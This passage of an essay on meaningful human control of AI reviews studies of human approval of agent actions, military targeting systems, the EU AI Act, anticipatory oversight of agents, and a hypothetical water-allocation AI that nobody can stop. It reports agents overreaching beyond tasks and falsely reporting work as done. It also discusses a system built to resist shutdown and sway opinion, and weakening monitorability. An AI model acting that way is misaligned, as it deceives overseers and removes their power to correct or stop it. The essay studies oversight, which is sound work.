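An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The people stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and the comparison leaves out safe commands that the check would have blocked needlessly. People guarding their own files might do better than 13.6 per cent, but only a far higher figure would change the conclusion.

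Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found more effective supervision in an easier setting. Each of 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach. The requests were in plain language, the session was short and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many technical ones. Some approvals of overreach may also have been sensible, since 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it helpful.

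A second group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less. They mostly chose "ask" as the rule, then said yes when the assistant asked. They still rated their control as highly as the others did, so a survey of how much control users feel they have would not have shown the difference.

Many failures in real use involve approvals that nobody could have given thoughtfully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems caused by AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,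 warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, so a company should not treat them as evidence that users trust the agent with more.

Such data can also be read more favourably. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Perhaps they had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. The reasons for the interruptions support this only in part. In 32 per cent of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Supervising the work in this way may or may not catch a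 dangerous command.

### The arithmetic of attention

The time available for each decision follows from a simple formula:

seconds per recommendation = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ recommendations per hour

The table applies it to some invented workloads.

| Reviewers | Recommendations per hour | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 120 |
| 1 | 450 | 8 |
| 5 | 300 | 60 |
| 50 | 300 | 600 |

In Yan's study, participants who approved everything spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That may be enough time to judge a lounge pass. If a proper check of a military target takes ten minutes, a system that proposes 300 targets an hour needs fifty reviewers working without breaks. An army that buys the system to save staff will not have that many reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that the US 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software with twenty people, matched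 the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The remaining staff might still check targets carefully, but only if most of the staff savings came from other tasks.

Finding rare errors this way takes many hours. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer spends eight seconds on each command, the reviewer sees a dangerous one about every 2.2 hours. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, stopping one dangerous command takes 16 hours of reviewing. At the 5 per cent rate from late in a session, it takes 44 hours. If every reviewer had an independent 13.6 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous command, it would take fifteen people reviewing each command to match the automated check. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so even fifteen would probably fall short.

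More time per item helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something. A reviewer who has only an out-of-date photograph may judge no better in ten minutes than in ten seconds.

### AI-assisted targeting

Most of the military AI in the news proposes targets and leaves the decision to a person. Such *decision-support systems* fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and governments can truthfully say that a human decides. Whether that person has real control again depends on how much time and information they have, and armies publish little about either.

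In Gaza, Israel used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, alleged that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked and knew that roughly one in ten was a mistake. The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect". They say the results reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the decisive human choice was made by the commander who set that threshold rather than by the analyst, though this doesn't settle whether the threshold was defensible.

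Ukrainian systems such as Delta and Kropyva combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Public data on how often these recommendations are wrong, or how long anyone spends reviewing them, is hard to find.

The most closely examined case comes from the war against Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that by September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility.

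AI's role in the strike remains an allegation. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, Bloomberg also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

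Petraeus may well be right, but that would not show that anyone had control. If the officials' account is accurate, an officer looking at the same outdated images had little reason to object. In terms of the tracking condition, the most important fact about the building, that it was a school, made no difference to what happened.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. Anthropic's experiment somewhat supports the use of AI for verification, since automated checks can catch what tired people miss. But a check that relies on the same outdated records will repeat the original error.

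The one early deployment that outside researchers have studied also provides no evidence that these systems make strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026) analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the US military introduced Maven, but this does not prove that the software was the cause, because the pace and aims of a campaign also change over time.

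### What Article 14 requires

European law already obliges some organisations to have effective human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. (The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so none of this applies to Maven.) Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

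- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

Organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

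The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The power to override is the easiest item to supply and the least informative. All of Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command, but 86 per cent approved it. Awareness of automation bias does not seem to be enough either, since the physicians did worse with flawed advice despite their 20-hour course. The West Point results are more encouraging. The cadets, whose education includes the limits of AI, followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. The findings on experts doing their own work suggest that a hospital or a court has a better chance of meeting the requirement than an office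 where someone works through a queue.

The Act obliges providers to *enable* people to notice and correct errors but does not specify how many they must catch. A company could therefore have trained overseers, a manual and a stop button, and the overseers might still change almost nothing. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a broader version of this complaint from Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms act as rubber stamps. Experiments since then mostly strengthen his argument where approvals are routine, and weaken it where experts have time, relevant information and a stake in the result.

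### Taking the blame without having had control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish borrowed the term for people who work with automated systems. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the organisation and the technology. This hides a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed, because somebody gets blamed anyway, usually whoever was closest to the machine.

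Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible such people feel. They had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose a response. An AI system left each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject all the options, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

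Restricting the options improved people's decisions only when a single option was left, so the AI's help made the drone safer only when the human had nothing to contribute. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require an overseer in such a design, and warn that designers might offer pseudo-choices to keep the overseer formally responsible. Adding a second option that no sensible person would pick might be enough to do this, and the overseer might even accept the blame.

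The study measured how responsible people *felt*, but an employer or a court may not care about that. The log will name the user who approved the setup script. At Minab, an inquiry focused on whoever made the final decision could overlook the people who let the images go out of date or cut the staff who might have noticed. The tracing condition partly guards against this because it requires a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Someone who formally approves a target or a command without the means to check it does not meet that requirement.

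### What has improved oversight

The best recent evidence for a specific remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The remedy combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests with a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other AI models. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be slight or considerable. The traffic light is also automated advice, and it would mislead physicians if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

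Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment in which this reduced over-reliance, but participants liked and trusted it less than designs that showed the answer at once. A product team that goes by user ratings would therefore remove the feature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. An organisation could, for instance, audit a sample of cases where the human agreed with the machine. Automation bias produces agreement, so an audit of overrides alone would miss it.

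Correcting the machine should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens add such effort by letting people accept with one click but making them fill in a form to object.

People also seem to engage more when they review a whole plan than when they approve a single action. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse 3 per cent of its requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan for reasons of taste, so the higher rate does not show that they catch more dangers, but a plan at least gives them something they can judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly treats expert attention as a scarce resource, and argues that software should check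 whatever needs no judgement and leave the other cases to people.

This division of labour has a drawback. According to the same paper, automation leaves people least prepared for the rare, critical cases in which their oversight matters most. A reviewer who sees one difficult case a month gets little practice. Employers could plant known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did once for its experiment, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would keep reviewers in practice and let employers measure how many errors the reviewers stop.

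## Does the standard still work for AI agents that act on their own for hours?

An AI agent can work alone for hours and still be under meaningful human control if people exercise most of that control before it starts and after it stops. They have to set out what matters and when the agent should come back to them, then check what it did. Today's agents do not reliably meet the conditions for this, and the researchers who have worked out the idea most fully think some uses should wait until agents do.

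### Too many steps to approve

An agent turns one instruction into a long series of actions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The hours measure difficulty, in the time a skilled person would need. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a 27-hour task might occupy one for an afternoon. (METR is the research organisation that runs these tests, mostly on software tasks with clearer instructions than real work provides.)

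The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move such figures by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put this one between 12 and 62 hours. Even at the low end, an agent takes more actions than anyone would want to approve.

Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux discuss a more ordinary case in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, published in September 2026. The leader of a research group has an AI agent manage her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules or declines meetings and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour.

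Suppose the agent handles forty items an hour, and she needs a minute to read each one and judge the proposed reply. Reviewing them all would take forty minutes of every hour, so she might as well answer the mail herself. If she goes faster, she will probably end up like the reviewers who let through most of the errors they were supposed to catch.

She could instead leave the agent alone and look at the totals on Friday. These invented figures show what she might miss:

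| Meeting requests from | Received | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Students wanting supervision | 10 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 10 |
| All | 60 | 18 |

Each refusal had a decent reason, because students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots. An overall refusal rate of 30 per cent looks unremarkable. She would notice the problem only if she looked at the students separately, and she would do that only if she already had them in mind. By then the students have gone a week without help. Other harms are harder to repair, such as when the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time to a colleague with a plausible reason to see it. The confidential work might then circulate far more widely than she would have allowed.

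### Control before and after the work

Baum and colleagues call both kinds of checking *reactive*, because the person responds to what the agent has done or is about to do. They propose adding *anticipatory oversight*, in which the person who delegates the work, the *principal*, sets the rules, values and stopping points before the agent starts.

The idea comes from the theory of *supervisory control*, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for machines that people no longer operate directly. Sheridan's supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the machine as it works, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. With an AI agent, teaching means configuring and prompting it. Monitoring is the hardest of these jobs to keep doing well, and the more a machine does by itself, the more constant monitoring cancels the benefit of using it. Baum and colleagues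 therefore shift the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching before the agent starts and to learning after it finishes.

Managers have long delegated in much this way. The management writer Peter Drucker advised them to give a subordinate goals and constraints, stay out of the work and assess the results. But a human secretary has professional training and picks up the habits of the office, and the manager can ask whether the secretary understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that none of this is reliably available with an AI agent. That may be slightly overstated, since language models learn a good deal about office life from their training data. However, they do not learn this group leader's commitments from it.

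She therefore has to write down what a human colleague would absorb. Baum and colleagues call the result a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, shown here with entries she might write:

- Purposes, with an order of priority. The agent should keep her calendar workable, but not at the expense of her mornings for research.
- Boundaries on what the agent may do. It may decline invitations, but it may not send unpublished manuscripts to anyone outside the group.
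- Considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as the importance of good relations with collaborators.
- Triggers for calling a person. The agent must stop and ask if a stranger requests data.

The triggers bring reactive oversight back at points she has chosen in advance.

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent respond to it. Training can make the model more likely to follow it, the agent's own software can restrict which tools it uses, and barriers outside the agent can limit its access to files or the network. Baum and colleagues expect a working system to need all three.

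### A week with the secretary agent

The principal goes through three phases (*specification*, *runtime* and *inspection*) and then starts again with a better agenda. During specification, much of what the group leader writes comes from her roles. Her institution has a confidentiality policy, her funder sets conditions, and as a supervisor she owes her students time. She can also test a draft on simulated mail to find cases it handles badly. Suppose she includes the confidentiality rule but forgets to mention her students, because nobody has ever had to remind her about them.

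At runtime, the agent works through the mail. When a student asks for an hour on Thursday, the agent declines because Thursday is full. It turns down a newspaper's request because the agenda lets it refuse unsolicited media requests. When a stranger asks for a dataset, the agent stops and asks its user.

On Friday she reviews the whole week and finds the eight refusals to students. Seeing them together, she recognizes a commitment that she had always held but never written down. She also finds that the newspaper's request came from a long-standing collaborator who sometimes works as a journalist. Her rule about the media was sensible but needed an exception, and Baum and colleagues doubt that a longer rule could have listed every such exception in advance. They therefore want the agenda to contain reasons that other reasons can outweigh, instead of a closed list of rules. People affected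 by the agent's work, such as the students, may also raise objections that she hadn't thought of.

She then revises the agenda. Supervision now takes priority over the press unless a funder's deadline falls on the same day, and the agent must ask her before refusing the same student a second time. Faster checks can happen within the week, and slower reviews can happen over months or years, for instance when a new job changes her duties.

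### The reasons the agent has to track

The agent responded well to *proximal* reasons, such as the full calendar on Thursday, but not to a *distal* one, her responsibility for her students. Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a way to make distal reasons trackable. The agenda states these reasons in a form that can affect what the agent does, and inspecting it shows where they are stated too vaguely or too rigidly.

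She could also test the tracking condition by replaying last week's mail in a simulation with the new agenda. If the agent still turns away eight of the ten students, it does not track the new priority, however clearly she has written it.

Veluwenkamp worried that good moral reasons may belong to nobody in particular, in which case tracking them cannot show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda belong to the principal because of the positions she holds. Anyone might have some reason to help a struggling student, but she has a duty to help these students because she supervises them. This answer is convincing for people with well-defined jobs, and Baum and colleagues accept that their account applies only when the principal has one.

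It also means that the agenda can be wrong. A group leader who didn't care about her students could leave them out of her agenda on purpose. An agent that followed it perfectly would then fail to track the reasons her role gives her.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose an AI agent handling a group leader's mail leaks a confidential draft in a kind of exchange that had never come up before. The agenda was good, the leader had inspected the agent's work every week, and nobody could have foreseen the leak. If responsibility requires fault, nobody is responsible. If it requires control over that message, there is still a responsibility gap whenever delegation goes wrong in this way, because she delegated her mail so that she would not have to control each message.

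Baum and colleagues therefore rely on what Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*. People are answerable if others may demand an explanation from them, and blameworthy if it would be fitting to blame or resent them. Answerability is strict when, like strict liability in law, it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. The collaborator whose draft leaked may demand an answer from the group leader even if she did everything well. She can justify what happened by replying that nothing was wrong with what the agent did, or excuse it by replying that something was wrong but it would be unfair to blame her. She can also deny that the agent caused the leak, or simply apologise. Blame comes into question only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

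The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to, and she had no opportunity to stop an unforeseeable leak. Kiener replies by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. She could not have caught this message, but she had many earlier chances to take precautions against leaks, including one with each version of the agenda. Her role required her to guard against leaks, and meeting that obligation did not end it.

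Strict answerability establishes less than the word "responsibility" may suggest. Matthias and Sparrow were looking for somebody who could fairly be blamed, and in the case of the leaked draft there is still no such person. Somebody owes an explanation, but Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay compensation. The collaborator may want only an honest account and a better agenda, but the family of someone killed by a machine would probably want more.

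There is also a danger of creating another moral crumple zone, because an employer may not distinguish demanding an explanation from assigning blame. Baum and colleagues reduce this danger by making the agent's provider answerable as well. When the provider's software fails, the provider and the group leader may each owe a full explanation, since one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

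### Four ways the cycle can fail

Baum and colleagues name four failures and match each to whoever has to answer for it:

- In a *specification failure*, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. The group leader leaves out her students, although she could have included them, and she has to answer for that.
- In a *translation failure*, the agenda does not reach the agent in a usable form. She writes that students come first unless a funder's deadline intervenes, and the software stores this as a rule to accept every student's request. The provider has to answer.
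- In a *compliance failure*, the agent does not act on an agenda that it has received correctly. The ban on sending out manuscripts is in place, and the agent forwards one anyway. Here too the provider has to answer.
- In an *inspection failure*, nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda. If the group leader skips her Friday review, she has to answer. If the log contains only the words "meeting declined", with no way to find out why, the provider does.

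These failures are harder to separate in a real product than in theory. When a language model receives the agenda as ordinary prose and then forwards the manuscript, it may have misread the rule or given it too little weight. The difference need not matter to the collaborator, since the provider is answerable either way. The boundary between specification and translation will cause more disputes, because the provider and the customer can always disagree about whether the agenda was vague or the software garbled a clear one.

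### What the principal must foresee

Baum and colleagues expect the principal to learn from what goes wrong, and do not expect anyone to write a complete agenda. Learning this way works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. The group leader can see the neglected students next week, but she cannot recall a manuscript. For actions that nobody can undo, she would do better to start with narrow boundaries and relax them as the agent proves reliable.

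She can also have the agent refer difficult questions to her, but answering them takes attention. If the agent handles forty items an hour and refers 5 per cent of them, she answers sixteen questions in an eight-hour day. If it refers half, she answers 160 and is back to approving a queue. The people in Yan's experiment who wrote standing rules were in much the same position, because they mostly chose "ask". But they supervised only one simulated day, so the result does not show whether repeated inspection would have improved their rules.

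### Whether the agent understands the agenda

The agent has to apply the agenda to cases that the agenda does not mention. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models handled tidy ethical examples well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts when these were mixed with many other details. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a mailbox contains many irrelevant details.

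The triggers have the same weakness, because an instruction to ask her whenever a student seems to be in difficulty works only if the agent recognises the difficulty. Barriers outside the agent are more dependable. A filter can block every attachment labelled confidential, regardless of the agent's judgement, but no simple filter can detect that a student is being neglected.

### What inspection can reveal

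Inspection needs records that a person can use. As Baum and colleagues point out, a million correct justifications are no help if nobody can read them. The secretary agent handles 1,600 items in a forty-hour week, and the group leader would need more than thirteen hours to review them at thirty seconds each. She will have to rely on a summary, probably written by other software, and trust that it includes the right patterns.

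Recent government and laboratory studies find that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that some of the properties oversight relies on are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated. If her agent were hard to monitor, the group leader would know that it had turned away eight students but could not find out why. She could not tell whether she had written a poor agenda, the software had garbled it or the agent had failed to follow it, so she would not know what to change or who owed the students an explanation.

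She should therefore also check sources other than the agent's own account, such as her calendar, her sent mail and what the students tell her. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported completing a task when they had not.

### Luck, paperwork and the case for waiting

Two group leaders might write identical agendas, yet only one might receive the strange message that leads to a leak. Philosophers use the term *moral luck* for cases like this, where how we judge people can depend on things they do not control. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal leaves some of this luck in place. The principal depends less on whether the agent happens to behave well in a given case, but she now depends on whether her agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. They reply that an unlucky principal is not at fault, because she can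 offer the excuse that she could not have anticipated the case. This protects her from unfair blame, but the two leaders are still treated differently in practice, since nobody will ask the lucky one to explain an agenda that led to no harm.

Another objection is that agendas, logs and revision histories may create an *illusion of control*, since a company could produce every document a regulator asks for without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework cannot prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to spot. An agenda that sets out reasons looks different from a list of stock prohibitions, and checking a week of actions against it is different from filing the logs. The principal also remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is in order. This helps an inspector who is willing to read closely. A stricter check would be to replay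 old cases with a changed agenda and see whether the agent behaves differently, because good documents alone cannot make it do so.

Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the technical demands of their proposal. The system must be able to represent an agenda as reasons with exceptions, people must be able to compare the agent's conduct with that agenda, and revisions must take effect promptly and reliably. They conclude that organisations should postpone using an agent for high-risk work if it cannot meet these demands, rather than accept weaker oversight. The secretary agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but an agent that screens job applicants would. Baum and colleagues leave open whether using a high-risk agent before it meets these demands would also violate Article 14.

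Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility covers a single principal with one or more agents. If a student also has a secretary agent, the two agents might settle on a meeting that complies with both agendas but suits neither person. Baum and colleagues leave to later work the question of who would have to answer for such outcomes.

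## Could a system pass the test while people have lost control?

A system could pass the test while people have lost control of it. It would meet the tracking condition if its behaviour followed the reasons people ought to act on, and the tracing condition if one engineer understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Both could be true even if nobody could ever stop the system. Requiring that people keep the power to intervene would fix this, though some researchers doubt that people need that power. Critics also say that the standard is vague, that its purpose is unclear, and that it rests on a hasty assumption that control is good.

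### A phrase everyone can sign

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagines three states that all support meaningful human control over weapons but define it differently. State X requires an informed person to approve everything the weapon does. State Y thinks it enough that a person watches and can veto. State Z counts the original programming as control. Crootof uses these three to show how little agreement lay behind the phrase's popularity. State Z's view is plausible, since she cites a report that an American delegate implied much the same in Geneva in 2014. Even so, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, the phrase was still the preferred term at a conference in Vienna with participants from more than 140 countries.

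More detailed definitions shift the dispute to other terms. Crootof expects that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's three components, they would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about what counts as an informed decision or proper training.

Merel Ekelhof complains in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that nobody knows what the concept means in practice. In a 2018 post for the ICRC, Ekelhof had already asked whether missions with crewed weapons meet the standard. A pilot who releases a bomb on a target that others chose may know little about that target, though people assume that crewed weapons meet the standard because an operator controls them directly. Either many ordinary air strikes fail the standard, or people exercise control through the whole procedure behind a strike. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor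 the best way to describe the human role.

Kozlovski cites Ekelhof and the philosopher Scott Robbins on how vague and contested the legal concept remains. Robbins examines the phrase word by word. The "human" might be the operator, the designer, a government or a person the system affects. For example, a cyclist who makes eye contact with a driver before crossing has a little control over what the car does, and loses it when software is driving. The thing under control might be the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI at all. These are separate questions more than competing answers to one question, so Robbins's list helps an assessor, who has to say which of them a verdict covers.

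Crootof also gives the best reply to the charge of vagueness, arguing that vague terms can be useful. States could agree that everyone has a right to life without first agreeing about abortion or capital punishment. The law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause superfluous injury, though neither term is precise. Accident law in many countries relies on "reasonable" care. Human Rights Watch (2016) adds that some areas of law already use control as a threshold for liability.

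This is a good reply for a country with courts, where judges have worked out what "reasonable" means case by case over a long time. It is weaker for the Geneva texts, which have no outside judge to interpret them, so an open term may stay open.

Crootof would limit the vagueness of "meaningful human control" with an *interpretive floor*, which would bar any reading that weakens the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Some campaigners might dislike the results. If an automatic interceptor endangered fewer civilians than one that waits for a person's approval, a rule requiring that approval would seem to violate this limit.

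### What is the control for?

Jovana Davidovic notes in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) that most policy proposals on AI weapons rely on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgement. But people can exert control in various ways, and Davidovic wants a taxonomy of them. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, says the taxonomy should cover the purposes, types and targets of human involvement.

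In earlier work, Davidovic distinguished five purposes of meaningful human control. When a parole board uses software to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, human control can serve some of these purposes without serving others.

| Purpose of the control | What the parole board would need |
|---|---|
| Safety and accuracy | A person wherever that reduces wrong decisions, which might be nowhere |
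| Responsibility | A named official who knows enough to form a justified view of the software's advice |
| Dignity | A person who makes the final decision |
| Consent and fair procedure | An explanation that the prisoner can use to challenge the score |
| Trust in the institution | Perhaps only the appearance of a person in charge |

If officials who override the software make more mistakes than it does, safety is a reason to remove them even though dignity is a reason to keep them. More research on error rates will not resolve that conflict. The purpose in the last row is the most awkward, because Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to expose control that exists only in appearance. Davidovic does not endorse that last purpose, but points out that an institution which has it will design its oversight to serve it.

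A defender of tracking and tracing can answer part of the objection. If the prisoner's interest in a hearing is among the relevant reasons, then software that doesn't allow one fails the tracking condition, and the assessor needs no separate standard for fair procedure. This reply doesn't work for dignity. Someone who thinks that only a person may decide on another person's liberty or life needs a separate rule, because a system can track every relevant reason without anyone deciding anything at the time.

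### A benevolent machine that nobody can stop

Suppose an AI system divides a river's water among forty farms. Years ago the farmers kept bribing the sluice gate operator, so the engineer who built the system sealed its controls. No password opens them, the housing resists crowbars, and the software orders its own spare parts. The system does the job extremely well. It holds water back before a drought, gives more to a farm whose well has failed, and has never favoured anybody.

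The system clearly tracks the facts. Whether it tracks the farmers' reasons depends on which kind of reason is meant. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which actually move people to act, from normative reasons, which should move them.

If the system has to track the farmers' motivating reasons, meaning what they want, it fails the test because it would keep running if they wanted it to stop. It fails even while all forty farmers are delighted with it, because the tracking condition concerns what the system would do if their reasons were different. No machine can do whatever people want and also keep running when they want it off.

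A defender of the system could still argue that it passes the test, even though the farmers can't stop it. Nozick counted only possibilities close to the actual one, and if the farmers are happy enough, the possibility that they would want to stop the system may be too remote to count. The software could help keep it remote if it also wrote the valley's newsletter. Or the defender could use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule that a system should set aside a proximal reason when it conflicts with a more distal one. Under that rule, the system should put the farmers' long-standing wish to keep their farms alive ahead of Tuesday's vote for a shutdown.

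On the normative reading, the system can pass the test without such help. Suppose a false rumour about poisoned water leads the farmers to vote for a shutdown. They have a motive to shut the system down but no good reason, so the gates keep working. If a better system came on the market, they would have a good reason to switch, and the old one would shut itself down. The system does what the farmers ought to want in every case, but nobody has any power over it.

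One could object that the farmers' right to run their own river is itself a normative reason. If that reason always outweighs the others, the system has to obey the farmers' vote and can therefore be stopped. If other reasons can outweigh it, the software decides when they do, and the farmers cannot appeal its decision.

The system also meets the formal tracing condition, which requires only that the engineer underst  what the system can do and accept that the farmers may fairly blame its maker for the results. The engineer's responsibility traces back to the day the controls were sealed, just as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. Kozlovski reads tracing more strictly, requiring a design that makes it technologically feasible for the responsible person to act on that responsibility. The engineer could do so only once, before sealing the controls. The condition leaves open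 when the person must be able to act, so it is unclear whether that is enough.

Kozlovski also describes tracking as a form of the *alignment problem*, the problem of making an AI system act in line with human values and reasons. That helps to explain the result. Alignment and control are easy to confuse because people tend to get what they want with either one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished them in 1960, treating the right purpose as what people have to rely on when they lack control. In a passage quoted in Sven Nyholm's *A new control problem?* (2022), he wrote that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire.

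Nyholm lists five aspects of control:

- whether a thing tracks our values, wishes or instructions
- how well we understand it
- whether we can monitor it
- whether we can intervene, and how precisely
- whether we can change it or stop it

The valley's system fully meets the tracking condition. The engineer understands it and anybody can watch the gates at the river, but nobody can intervene or stop it. The two conditions cover understanding and monitoring, the first items on Nyholm's list, but leave out the ability to intervene or stop the system, which comes at the end.

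### Is a power to intervene needed?

Several of the early definitions that Crootof collected already included such a power. The Red Cross's, for example, asked for a human ability to deactivate the weapon. The requirement became less prominent when philosophers at TU Delft replaced the lists with two conditions, but the university's *What is meaningful human control?* still describes meaningful control as "a way to affect the outcome".

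One argument for giving the farmers a switch to stop the valley's system is safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would destroy a harvest worth 100. With a switch, the farmers would notice the fault and stop the system in time in 60 per cent of such cases, so the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100, or 1.2. But if the system is sound, there is a 10 per cent chance that a rumour makes them stop it anyway, at a cost of 5, so the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.49. The saving is larger than the loss, so on these figures the switch is worth having.

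The switch stops being worth having once the chance of a fault falls below about 0.8 per cent. If the farmers caught only 13.6 per cent of faults, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, that threshold would rise to about 3.5 per cent, and the switch would do more harm than good. Real farmers would probably do better, because a dried-out field is easier to notice than one bad command among fifty. Still, the safety argument for the switch weakens as machines improve, and on its own it implies that people should one day give the switch up.

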